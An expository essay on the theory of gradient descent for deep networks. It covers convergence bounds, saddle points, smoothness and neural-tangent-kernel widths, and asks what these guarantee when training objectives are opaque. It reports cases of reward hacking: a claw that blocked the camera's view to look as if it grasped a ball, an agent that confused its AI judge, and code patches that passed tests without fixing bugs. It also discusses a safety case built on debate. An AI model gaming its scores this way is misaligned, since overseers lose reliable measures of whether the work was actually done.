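# Theoretical guarantees for deep networks trained by gradient descent on objectives that are hard to inspect

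## What gradient descent does and what a guarantee says

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that make the function useful, usually by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes all the parameters slightly in the direction that improves a score fastest. Mathematicians have proved many theorems about gradient descent, but most cover one part of what a user of the finished system would want to know, under assumptions that real training only partly meets.

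### Loss, gradient and step

Each layer of a typical network takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of parameters, adds a second list of parameters, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result goes to the next layer. The number of layers is the depth D, and the number of entries in a layer's list is its width. We write w for all the parameters together and h(x; w) for the network's output on input x. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest had eight layers and about 60 million parameters (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016, *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*), and current language models have billions.

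Suppose there are n training examples, each an input x with a correct answer y, its label. A loss function ℓ measures how wrong one output is; squared error, (output − y)², is the simplest. The training loss is the average over the examples:

F(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

The gradient ∇F(w) is the list of slopes of F, one for each parameter. One step of gradient descent replaces w with w − α∇F(w), where the positive number α is the learning rate.

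A model with one parameter shows the procedure. Let h(x; w) = wx, with two examples: input 1 with label 3, and input 2 with label 4. The training loss is ½[(w − 3)² + (2w − 4)²] and its slope is 5w − 11. At w = 0 the loss is 12.5 and the slope is −11, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves w to 1.1, where the loss is about 3.4. Further steps approach w = 2.2, where the slope is zero. The loss there is 0.4 rather than zero because no value of w fits both examples exactly. A learning rate of 0.5 would move w from 0 to 5.5, past the minimum, and raise the loss to about 27.6.

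With billions of examples, computing the full gradient at each step takes too much computation, so practitioners estimate it from a small random subset, called a minibatch. This method is stochastic gradient descent. In the example above, a step from w = 0 using only the first example ends at 0.6, and one using only the second ends at 1.6. Their average is 1.1, where the full-gradient step ends, so the estimate is correct on average, although each individual step is off. The error persists even at the minimum, w = 2.2, where the two examples have slopes of −1.6 and +1.6, so a step based on either one moves w away. Bottou and colleagues use this error to explain why the method makes fast progress early and then slows sharply, and why convergence proofs often use a learning rate that shrinks over time.

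A network is trained to predict labels that aren't already known, so the loss that matters is the population loss, the expected loss on a new example from the same source as the training examples. The standard theory assumes that all examples are drawn independently from one fixed source. Without further conditions, a low training loss implies nothing about the population loss. For example, a function that stores every training example and outputs random labels for all other inputs has a training loss of zero.

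### From predicting text to earning reward

A language model's main training needs no human labels. The network takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. If a context is followed by "mat" 30% of the time, the network minimizes its average loss by giving "mat" a probability of 0.3.

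Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document this process for a family of models whose data and code they released in full. As Bottou and colleagues point out, gradient descent works directly on the population loss when every step uses fresh examples, but on the training loss when it returns to the same finite set. Because Ettinger and colleagues pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from a collection of about 6 trillion, their training was close to the fresh-data case, although the collection may repeat some documents. The examples are also only approximately independent, since web text contains so many copies that Ettinger and colleagues built new tools to remove duplicates.

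A second phase, post-training, turns the text predictor into a model that answers questions and carries out tasks. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model, post-training took about 9 of 56 days and ended with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model acts as a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs or actions, and each output receives a numerical reward. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) formally describes a task environment as a set of possible observations, a set of possible actions, a transition function that gives the next observation, and a reward function. When the model answers a single question, the prompt is the observation and the answer is the action, while a coding agent goes through many rounds of observation and action.

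Training now raises the expected reward, or equivalently lowers its negative. Unlike in prediction, the policy produces its own training data, so changing w changes which outputs get a score. There is also nobody to supply the correct output. If a policy gives the only rewarded answer a probability of 10%, eight independent attempts will all miss it 43% of the time. When that happens, the attempts contain no information about what the rewarded answer would have been.

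### Scores that nobody can read off

With squared error and a label of 4, anyone can rank all possible outputs without running anything. The best output is 4, and every other output is worse by the square of its distance from 4. An opaque objective, by contrast, is a training score that developers can compute for any given output, but they cannot read off or list all the outputs that score highly. Three kinds of opaque objective are common in current post-training.

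One objective that is hard to inspect is the learned reward model, a second network trained on human judgements of which of two answers is better. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes reinforcement learning guided by reward models tailored to each domain's success criteria. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten well-ranked open reward models to score every one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 or 256,000 such answers, depending on the model's vocabulary. Scoring them all is feasible, but the larger vocabulary gives some 65 billion two-token answers, and scoring every possible paragraph is infeasible.

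The ten reward models also differed in what they ranked highest. When Christian and colleagues used them to rank several thousand things, people and concepts, five put "Unconditional love" first, one put "Sports bra" first and another "Gödel, Escher, Bach". With a squared-error loss, the best output is the label, which anyone can see. The output a reward model scores highest instead depends on millions or billions of learned parameters, and similar training evidently does not determine what it is.

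Another hard-to-inspect objective is the judgment of a grader, human or AI. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an experiment in which people rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball. They had no labels to compare with and could judge only by appearance. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it looked like it was grasping the ball.

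AI graders often work from a written rubric, but the judgements that go into the score can still be hard to inspect. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) calculates its score as the share of rubric criteria met, with weights of 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3 by severity, penalties for certain faults, and a floor at zero. Another language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the formula doesn't show how it decides. *Autorubric* (2026) describes rubric rewards as "interpretable but not deterministically verifiable", which seems right. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) treats applying the rubric reliably as a separate problem from designing it, and first trains the grader on the median verdicts of several stronger models. That may well reduce error, but the score still depends on other networks' judgements. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a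 test environment for AI agents, reports that during reinforcement learning an agent learned to produce outputs that confused the AI judge into passing them, and that adding a further check stopped the problem.

The remaining case is an automatic checker, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as replacing the learned reward model with a deterministic rule-based program. This comes close to labelled data for an arithmetic problem with one numerical answer, but not for software, because the checker runs a finite set of tests and infinitely many programs pass any such set, including wrong ones. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives the example of a checker that runs only the visible tests and so can reward code that never implements the intended function.

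*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) measured how often this happens in existing data. Of 873 executed attempts from one coding model's training set, 19.4% passed their tests with a patch that behaved differently from the real fix on a case the bug report described, even though the tests could be inspected in full. Improving the tests was also hard. When language models wrote additional tests, 61.9% of the new tests rejected the correct fix.

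An objective can be fully explicit and still hard to inspect. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes the central challenge for theory as "not opacity, but complexity". Architecture, data, task and learning rule are all written down, and researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value. This makes theorems possible, because a proof about gradient descent needs the score to be a definite function but doesn't require anyone to understand it. However, although researchers can inspect every training sample, the data as a whole have, in the paper's words, "defied simple characterization". A reward model's high-scoring outputs can likewise be inspected one by one but are hard to characterize as a whole. Human graders are a less explicit objective, since they have no recorded weights or update rule.

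### Four claims

Suppose someone wants a mathematical guarantee that a trained system will behave acceptably. The argument would need four claims:

1. Training reaches a low loss, or a high reward.
2. The low loss carries over to fresh examples from the same source.
3. A good score means that the target, the thing the designers wanted to measure, is served.
4. Good average performance means acceptable behaviour in particular situations, including new ones.

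These claims are separate because each can fail while the others hold. In the one-parameter example, an oversized learning rate keeps training from reaching a low loss. The function that memorises its examples reaches zero loss on them but fails on new ones. The claw may well have collected its reward as reliably in new trials as in old ones, but it still did not grasp the ball. As an example of the last claim failing, Ngo and colleagues cite an agent that was rewarded for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so it made sense to collect every key. The reward was for the right thing and the agent's average training score was good, but in tests where keys outnumbered boxes, it kept competently collecting keys it could not use.

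*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, is the nearest published parallel. It sets out what a developer would have to show about an AI research agent trained by debate, a game in which two AI systems argue and a judge rewards the winner. The developer would have to show that training came close to the game's best equilibrium, that the agent errs in at most a small fraction of cases at that equilibrium, that the error rate stays low in deployment, and that the setting can tolerate the errors that remain. The sketch makes no separate claim that performance carries over to new examples, because it relies on continued training during deployment to keep the error rate low.

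Buhl and colleagues do not think a strong argument of this kind is possible yet. Among other gaps, they have no good evidence that gradient descent avoids getting stuck in a poor local solution, though they suggest that learning theory might supply some. They also restrict the sketch to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. The argument depends heavily on this restriction, because a bound on the error rate does not limit how harmful each error is. An error rate of 0.1% over a million actions allows a thousand errors, and these could fall on any of the actions. They therefore assume that every error has the worst possible outcome and ask whether the total damage would be tolerable. This reasoning does not work in settings where a single action can be disastrous.

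### Reading a theorem

Hoeffding's inequality, which Bottou and colleagues state for error rates, is short enough to show what to look for. Fix a prediction function and test it on n independent examples. With probability at least 1 − η, its observed error rate differs from its true error rate by at most

√( ln(2/η) / 2n )

For 10,000 examples and η = 0.05, this comes to about 1.4 percentage points. A classifier with an observed error rate of 2% would have a true error rate of at most 3.4%, with 95% confidence.

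The guarantee holds only if the examples are independent, they come from the same source as the later cases, and the function is fixed before anyone looks at the examples. The last condition fails on the training set, because training chose the function for doing well on those examples. It holds on a held-out test set unless the developers have used the test results to choose among models.

Hoeffding's inequality is a worst-case statement that covers every possible data source, which makes its bound loose. For a classifier whose true error rate is 2%, the observed rate would ordinarily fall within about 0.3 percentage points of it, a fifth of the guaranteed margin. Average-case results describe what typically happens under a specified model of the data or of the starting parameters. They can be far more accurate, but they do not rule out atypical cases. Simon and colleagues prefer average-case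 results for the "learning mechanics" they hope to build.

Hoeffding's inequality is worst-case over data sources, but the quantity it bounds is an average over examples. A worst-case theorem about population loss therefore limits how badly the network does on any one input only as far as the average implies.

Some theorems apply before training starts. They show that if the loss has certain properties, a given number of steps will suffice. Such a result could in principle guide a decision about whether to train a system at all. Other theorems compute a number from a finished network, as the test-set calculation does. These results can be much tighter because they use facts about the network that training produced, but they come too late for that decision.

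Comparing two methods' guarantees can be misleading when the constants are left out. For a well-behaved class of losses, Bottou and colleagues give the work needed to come within ε of the minimum as proportional to n ln(1/ε) for full gradient descent and to 1/ε for the stochastic version, where n is the number of examples. With a million examples and ε = 0.001, those expressions are about 6.9 million and 1,000. But each omits a constant multiplier, and if the stochastic method's were ten thousand times larger, full gradient descent would take less work. Constants matter for bounds on error rates too. A bound of 300% is true but uninformative, because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

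Partly for such reasons, practitioners seldom use the classical bounds on the gap between training and population loss. Bottou and colleagues note that measuring the gap on held-out examples is usually easier. With an opaque objective, though, the same reward model, grader or checker used in training also scores the held-out examples, so a policy that has learned to exploit a loophole in it can score well on those too.

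## Convergence to points where the gradient vanishes

The first of the four claims was that training reaches a low loss. The standard theorems about gradient descent prove the weaker result that the gradient is close to zero at some step. They also assume that the loss is smooth, and the losses of deep networks are not. A 2026 result avoids this assumption for one class of networks, but its guarantee weakens quickly as depth increases.

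### The descent lemma

A loss F is smooth if its gradient changes by at most a fixed constant L times the distance moved:

‖∇F(u) − ∇F(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖

The bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. In the one-parameter example above, the slope was 5w − 11, so L = 5.

Smoothness limits how misleading the gradient at one point can be about the loss nearby. Along the straight line from u to v, a fraction s of the way, the gradient differs from ∇F(u) by at most sL‖v − u‖. Adding up these differences along the line gives the descent lemma, which Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, use as their starting point:

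F(v) ≤ F(u) + ∇F(u)·(v − u) + (L/2)‖v − u‖²

Let u be the current parameters w and let v be the result of one gradient step with learning rate α = 1/L. The middle term becomes −‖∇F(w)‖²/L and the last becomes ‖∇F(w)‖²/(2L), so the step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇F(w)‖²/(2L). In the example, the slope at w = 0 is −11, which guarantees a drop of 121/10 = 12.1. The step moves w to 2.2, and the loss falls by exactly 12.1, from 12.5 to 0.4. For other learning rates the guaranteed drop is α(1 − αL/2)‖∇F(w)‖², which falls to zero at α = 2/L. In the example 2/L is 0.4, and the learning rate that overshot was 0.5. Real networks often train at learning rates well above 2/L, for reasons that a later section covers.

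The loss can't fall below its lowest possible value, F*. Over T steps the drops therefore add up to at most F(w₀) − F*, where w₀ is the starting point. The smallest of T numbers is no larger than their average, so

min ‖∇F(wₜ)‖² ≤ 2L(F(w₀) − F*)/T

Gradient descent reaches a gradient of length ε or less within 2L(F(w₀) − F*)/ε² steps, which is the 1/T rate. If L is 100, the starting loss is 10 above the minimum and ε is 0.01, the bound is 20 million steps. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, though L may grow with the network. Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* that the theorem does not guarantee a small gradient at the last step.

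### Noisy gradients

Minibatch training replaces the exact gradient with an estimate. Ghadimi and Lan assume that the estimate is right on average and that its expected squared error never exceeds some number σ². Each step can then add up to Lα²σ²/2 to the expected loss. If α is at most 1/L, the average expected squared gradient norm over T steps is at most

2(F(w₀) − F*)/(αT) + αLσ²

Longer training shrinks only the first term. A smaller learning rate shrinks the second but enlarges the first. The best compromise is to make α proportional to 1/√T, and the whole bound then falls as 1/√T instead of 1/T. Halving the length of the gradient therefore takes 16 times as many steps, compared with 4 times for exact gradients. Because nobody observes the exact gradient, nobody can tell at which step it was smallest, so Ghadimi and Lan's method returns the parameters from a randomly chosen step.

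The limit on the noise is a stronger assumption than it looks. In the one-parameter example, the slope from a single training example differs from the full slope by ±(3w − 5), and the square of this difference has no upper limit as w grows.

The result can still cover objectives that are hard to inspect. Ghadimi and Lan meant it to apply to, among others, objectives available only through a black-box simulation and objectives whose data distribution depends on the parameters, as it does when a policy generates its own training data. They also treat the case where the algorithm receives only scores, not gradients. Their bound on the number of steps then grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so it is very large for networks with billions of them.

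No algorithm working from such noisy gradients can beat the 1/√T rate in the worst case. In *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019) proved that every such algorithm needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε⁴ on some smooth losses, which matches stochastic gradient descent up to a constant. They build a loss whose relevant parameters form a chain. An exact gradient reveals at most one new link at a time, and reaching a gradient below ε requires a number of links proportional to 1/ε². They then concentrate all the noise on the next link, so that a query reveals it only with a probability proportional to ε²/σ². Each link therefore takes on the order of σ²/ε² queries to find, and multiplying by the number of links gives a total on the order of σ²/ε⁴.

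The lower bound uses artificial losses with very many parameters, so it does not show that real networks train this slowly. It also depends on the assumptions. If the gradient on the same random example changes smoothly between nearby points, on average, then methods that query two points with the same example need only about 1/ε³ queries. Arjevani and colleagues show that this rate is also the best possible.

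### Saddle points

A point with zero gradient can be a minimum, a maximum, or a saddle point, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) uses the function ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y², which has minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and a saddle at the origin. Gradient descent started on the line y = 0 goes to the saddle. If y starts tiny but nonzero, each step multiplies it by about 1 + α, where α is the step size. With α = 0.1, a start at y = 0.001 reaches 0.1 after about 49 steps and moves on towards a minimum. A randomly chosen start has zero probability of landing exactly on the line y = 0.

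Lee and colleagues proved this in general for strict saddles, where the loss curves downwards in at least one direction (formally, the matrix of second derivatives has a negative eigenvalue). If F is smooth and the learning rate α is below 1/L, gradient descent from a random start converges to any given strict saddle with probability zero. Near the saddle, by a standard theorem about dynamical systems, the points that converge to it lie on a surface of lower dimension, which has zero volume. To extend this to the rest of the space, they run gradient descent backwards from the surface. Two different points u and v can't land on the same point after one step, because the distance between them would have to equal α‖∇F(u) − ∇F(v)‖, which is less than ‖u − v‖. Each step is therefore reversible, and its inverse maps sets of zero volume to sets of zero volume, so the set of all starting points that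 ever reach the surface has zero volume.

Later work loosened the conditions. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) does not require a global smoothness constant. According to *Block Coordinate Descent Only Converge to Minimizers* (2017), the 2016 result instead requires a convex domain that gradient steps never leave. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) allows learning rates that change over time and applies the result to deep networks without nonlinear functions.

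Even when gradient descent eventually escapes saddle points, it can take exponentially long to do so. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, even for fairly natural random starts on functions that aren't pathological. Adding a little random noise to the parameters fixes this. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, proved that gradient descent with such noise reaches a point with a gradient of size at most ε and almost no downward curvature in about 1/ε² steps, times factors that grow only with powers of the logarithm of the number of parameters. Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues extended the result to stochastic gradients, with about 1/ε⁴ steps if the gradient on each example is itself smooth. Without that condition, their bound is multiplied by the number of parameters. Minibatch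 noise is not guaranteed to have the same effect because, as Lee and colleagues note, it is often weak in some directions.

Deep networks also have saddles that are not strict, which the theorem does not cover. One example is the point a = b = c = 0 for the loss (abc − 1)², which comes from a three-layer network with one parameter per layer. The gradient and all second derivatives are zero there, yet the loss falls if all three parameters increase together.

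### Global minima in the worst case

Even a method that always found a local minimum could end at a poor one. Finding the global minimum is NP-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as thousands of other problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

Blum and Rivest's classic proof for neural networks uses a network with only three units, two hidden and one output. Each unit outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. They showed that a training set can encode the puzzle of colouring each item in a collection red or blue so that no group in a given list of groups has only one colour. Each item gets its own input coordinate, and the point where only that coordinate is 1 and the rest are 0 is labelled negative. For each group, the point where only its members' coordinates are 1 is labelled positive, and so is the origin.

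In the central case of the proof, the network outputs 1 only where both hidden units do. For each item's point, at least one hidden unit must therefore output 0, and that unit determines the item's colour. If a group were entirely red, the red unit would output 1 at the origin and 0 at each member's point, so it would also output 0 at the sum of those points, which contradicts the group's positive label. A perfect fit therefore gives a valid colouring, and the reverse also holds. An algorithm that always found the best parameters efficiently would solve every such puzzle efficiently.

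Lee and colleagues mention that even finding a local minimum is NP-hard in the worst case. This is consistent with their theorem because the hard cases include functions with flat stationary points that are not strict saddles. Such hardness results concern the worst possible data and leave open whether ordinary data are easy. They also depend on the size of the network. With enough width, gradient descent provably reaches zero training loss, as the next section explains.

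### Why networks are not smooth

The simplest deep network has two layers with one parameter each, a and b, and no nonlinear function. Trained on the single input 1 with label 1, it has the loss (ab − 1)². The second derivative with respect to b is 2a², which grows without limit as a grows, so the gradient has no Lipschitz constant L that holds everywhere.

In one step from a = 1, b = 0, a learning rate of 0.1 moves b to 0.2 and lowers the loss from 1 to 0.64. From a = 10, b = 0, where the loss is also 1, the same learning rate moves b to 2 and raises the loss to 361. From that same point, a learning rate of 0.005 would reach zero loss in one step.

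It would be enough for the loss to be smooth in the region that training visits. But the parameters can grow without bound even as the loss falls, since ab can stay near 1 however large a becomes. A proof has to show separately that the parameters stay bounded, or account for their growth.

Several groups have therefore proposed weaker conditions than smoothness. The best known, (L₀, L₁)-smoothness, lets the curvature reach L₀ + L₁‖∇F‖. Others bound the curvature by any increasing function of the gradient norm, or by a function of the loss. Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, object that researchers have mostly checked these conditions by experiment, and that the conditions hold mathematically only for special networks. The two-parameter loss supports their objection. Wherever ab = 1, the loss and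 the gradient are both zero, but the sharpness is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 at a = b = 1 and about 200 at a = 10, b = 0.1. Because the sharpness grows without limit along this curve, no function of the loss or the gradient norm can bound it.

### A rate for feedforward networks of any shape

Mu and Klabjan instead bound the change in the gradient in terms of the size of the parameters. They study feedforward networks, where each layer passes its output only to the next and the last layer outputs a single number. They claim the first convergence rate for gradient descent on such networks that holds for any width, depth, starting point and dataset. The nonlinear functions must grow no faster than linearly and have bounded slopes that change smoothly. Tanh, the sigmoid and GELU meet these conditions; GELU is a rounded version of ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss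 must be a smooth function of the network's output, as squared error is.

Working through the network layer by layer, they show that the gradient changes by at most the distance moved times a polynomial in the parameter norms at the two endpoints. Its degree is 2D − 2, where D is the depth. For D = 2 this is a degree of 2, in line with the sharpness of 2(a² + b²) above. There is also a factor that depends on the current loss. The result is a new descent lemma, under which every step lowers the loss if the learning rate is

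αₜ = 1 / [ρ(1 + √F(wₜ))(1 + ‖wₜ‖ + ‖wₜ‖² + … + ‖wₜ‖^(2D−2))]

Here ρ is a constant that depends on the depth, the width, the data and the functions used. The formula needs only the current loss and parameter norm, so a program can calculate it at every step.

Each step now lowers the loss by at least αₜ‖∇F(wₜ)‖²/2D. Adding up the drops as before gives

min ‖∇F(wₜ)‖² ≤ 2D·F(w₀) / (α₀ + α₁ + … + α_{T−1})

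If the parameters grew too fast, the learning rates could shrink so quickly that their sum, which is in the denominator of the bound on the gradient norm, would level off. The parameters can move far only if the gradients are large, but large gradients lower the loss, which can fall by at most F(w₀). Mu and Klabjan rule out the problem by showing by induction that ‖w_T‖^(2D−2) grows no faster than T^((D−1)/D). The learning rates therefore add up to at least a constant times T^(1/D), so the smallest squared gradient norm falls at least as fast as 1/T^(1/D).

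For D = 2, this is the 1/√T rate of noisy gradient descent, even though the gradients are exact. Halving the bound on the squared gradient norm multiplies the number of steps by 2^D, which is 4 at D = 2 and 1,024 at D = 10. Halving the bound on the norm itself multiplies it by 4^D, or about a million at D = 10. If the parameters stay within a known distance of zero, a constant learning rate restores the 1/T rate, but the constants still grow exponentially with depth.

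Those constants can force the learning rate to be very small. For a tanh network with squared error, images of 3,072 numbers between −1 and 1, and no layer wider than the input, Mu and Klabjan's formula gives a ρ of about 25 million with two layers and 13 billion with four. The theorem therefore permits only learning rates below 0.00000004, even with two layers. Their own experiments use constant learning rates of 0.05 to 0.1.

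Mu and Klabjan trained networks with hidden layers of 512 units on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They kept the formula's dependence on loss and parameter norm but replaced ρ with a tuned constant, so the experiments test how the guaranteed learning rate varies rather than its actual size. The resulting schedule started high and decayed, and it gave faster and more stable training than constant learning rates of similar size.

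Mu and Klabjan also tested whether depth slows training. Extra layers normally add parameters, so they made all the layers share one set of weights and varied only the number of layers. Deeper versions converged more slowly, and the eight-layer one was slowest even though its learning rate was higher for much of the run. They take this to suggest that the dependence on depth is fundamental, at least for the broader class of models that their proof covers. That seems too strong, because slower training at greater depth is compatible with many rates besides 1/T^(1/D), and they have no lower bound.

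The two-layer version was an exception. Its loss fell quickly, then levelled off above all the others. When they extended training from 100 passes through the data to 1,000, the parameter norm kept growing although the loss had apparently settled. They interpret this as convergence to a stationary point at infinity. Their theorem allows this, since the gradient can approach zero without the parameters converging.

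The theorem does not cover much of current practice. It excludes plain ReLU because that function's slope jumps at zero. It assumes exact gradients, although the CIFAR-10 experiments used minibatches. It also does not cover attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different tokens, or Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that scales each parameter's step separately.

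Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, does cover a common type of transformer, the attention-based design behind current language models, and proves that gradient descent converges to the neighbourhood of a stationary point from almost all starting points. Wang calls the assumptions mild, but Mu and Klabjan disagree. By their account, the proof needs a layer wider than the number of training examples times the dimension of the data. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that would be more than 150 million units. They also say the proof gives no convergence rate. Neither result yet gives a usable rate for the networks that developers train in practice.

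### What a small gradient implies

The descent lemmas for exact gradients all guarantee that the loss ends lower than it started, but they don't guarantee a large decrease. Suppose a single sigmoid unit, whose output lies between 0 and 1, has one parameter w and one training example with input 1 and label 0. At w = 10 its squared error is 0.9999, almost the worst possible, but the slope is only about 0.0001. A test for a vanishing gradient would classify this network as nearly converged.

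A small gradient does imply a low loss when a further inequality links the two. For the two-parameter network,

‖∇F‖² = 4(a² + b²)F

If a² + b² is at least 1, a squared gradient norm of 0.01 means the loss is at most 0.0025. At the origin, however, the gradient is zero but the loss is 1. Proofs that training reaches zero loss usually show that the parameters stay in a region where a similar inequality bounds the loss in terms of the gradient norm.

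A zero gradient does not determine which function the model has learned, even when the loss is also zero. For example, suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on the single input (1, 1) with label 2. The parameters (2, 0) and (0, 2) both give zero loss and zero gradient, but on the input (1, 0) they predict 2 and 0 respectively.

When the objective is opaque, the gradient that vanishes is that of the score. The policy that put the claw between the camera and the ball may well have been close to a stationary point of its reward. If so, further training would have done little to change it.

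## Zero training error in very wide networks

The loss can be high even when the gradient is small, so the theorems of the previous section don't show that training succeeds. Several groups have proved that gradient descent brings the training loss to zero exponentially fast when the network's layers are very wide compared with the number of training examples. Their proofs track the errors on the training examples rather than the parameters.

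### How the errors shrink

Let uᵢ = h(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ be the error on training example i, and let the loss be F = ½Σuᵢ². The algebra is simplest for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the learning rate goes to zero. The parameters move continuously with velocity −∇F, and time t corresponds to the learning rate times the number of steps.

By the chain rule, ∇F = Σⱼ uⱼ∇h(xⱼ; w). The error on example i changes at the rate ∇h(xᵢ; w)·dw/dt, so

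duᵢ/dt = −Σⱼ Kᵢⱼuⱼ, where Kᵢⱼ = ∇h(xᵢ; w)·∇h(xⱼ; w)

or du/dt = −Ku for short. The matrix K is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in a paper of that name. The entry Kᵢⱼ measures how much a correction to the error on example j also changes the prediction for example i.

The total squared error ‖u‖² changes at the rate −2uᵀKu, which is at most −2λ‖u‖², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K. If λ never falls below some positive number λ₀ during training, then

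‖u(t)‖² ≤ e^(−2λ₀t) ‖u(0)‖²

Showing that this number stays positive is enough to prove that the loss goes to zero, even if the loss is a very complicated function of the parameters.

For the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, K is constant because the gradient with respect to the weights is the input. For the nearly identical inputs (0.707, 0.071) and (0.707, −0.071), the diagonal entries of K are about 0.505 and the off-diagonal entries about 0.495. The eigenvalues are 1, for errors that are equal on the two examples, and 0.01, for errors that are opposite. Equal errors shrink as e^(−t) and fall to 1% of their starting size in 4.6 units of time, while opposite errors shrink as e^(−0.01t) and take 460.

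Suppose the errors start at (1, 0), which is the sum of an equal part (½, ½) and an opposite part (½, −½). At t = 4.6 they are about (0.48, −0.47). The model has fitted the average of the two labels but has barely begun to fit their difference. If the inputs were identical, the smaller eigenvalue would be zero and the model could never fit two different labels.

Real data also have a wide spread of eigenvalues. For 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, Jacot and colleagues estimated the three largest as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The error component for the first eigenvalue is nearly the same on every image and would shrink to 1% of its initial size in about 100 units of time. The component for the second would take about 4,300 units, and hundreds of others would take even longer.

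### Why width holds the kernel still

In a deep network K depends on the parameters, so it changes during training and its smallest eigenvalue could fall to zero. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, show why this doesn't happen in a very wide network with two layers:

h(x; w) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ max(0, wᵣ·x)

Here m is the width, and each aᵣ is 1 or −1 at random. Training changes only the vectors wᵣ, whose entries start as independent random numbers of typical size 1. Unit r is active on an input x if wᵣ·x is at least zero. For this network, Kᵢⱼ equals xᵢ·xⱼ times the fraction of units active on both xᵢ and xⱼ.

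At the start of training, that fraction is an average over m independent random units, so it approaches a fixed value as m grows. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) also uses the law of large numbers for the initial kernel of deeper networks.

The factor 1/√m means that no single unit has to move far during training. If every wᵣ moves about 1/√m in a helpful direction, each unit changes the output by about 1/m, and the m units together change it by about 1. With a million units, each vector moves by about 0.001. The kernel changes only when units switch between active and inactive. For an input of length 1, a unit that moves a distance R can switch only if wᵣ·x started within R of zero, which has probability at most 0.8R. For any given input, fewer than one unit in a thousand would therefore switch.

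The errors shrink quickly only if K barely changes, and K barely changes only if the errors shrink before the weights have moved far. Du and colleagues avoid this circularity by comparing two distances, R and R′. As long as no weight vector has moved further than R, the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above half its initial limit. As long as the eigenvalue stays there, the errors and hence the gradients shrink exponentially, so no weight vector can move further than R′, which is proportional to 1/√m. If m is large enough that R′ is smaller than R, neither condition can be the first to fail, so both hold throughout training.

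### The widths that the theorems need

Jacot and colleagues consider fully connected networks of any depth with smooth nonlinear functions, in the limit of infinite width. They prove that K starts at a fixed matrix and stays there for any finite training time. The matrix depends on the inputs, the depth, the nonlinear function and the scale of the random initialization. Its eigenvalues are all positive if the inputs are distinct and have length 1, the network has at least two layers, and the nonlinear function isn't a polynomial. Training doesn't reach zero loss in finite time, but *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training* (2019) credits Arora and colleagues with extending the result that K stays fixed to unlimited training time for squared error.

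The limit also depends on dividing each layer's sum by the square root of the width. The survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) reports that the starting kernel grows without bound as the width increases under the parameterization practitioners typically use. Other scalings, explained in the next section, let the network's internal features keep changing even at infinite width.

Du and colleagues give a finite width for their two-layer network. If the inputs have length 1, no two are parallel and the labels are bounded, the training loss falls exponentially with probability at least 1 − δ as long as the width is at least a constant times

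n⁶ / (λ₀⁴δ³)

where λ₀ is now the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel. The result holds for ordinary gradient descent as well as gradient flow, with a learning rate of order λ₀/n². For 1,000 examples, n⁶ is 10¹⁸. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 it is about 1.6 × 10²⁸, and dividing by λ₀⁴ and δ³ makes the requirement larger, since λ₀ can't exceed ½ for this network. Du and colleagues also trained networks on 1,000 random inputs with random labels, necessarily at far smaller widths. Wider networks converged faster, fewer of their units switched, and their weight vectors stayed closer to the start, all of which fits the proposed mechanism.

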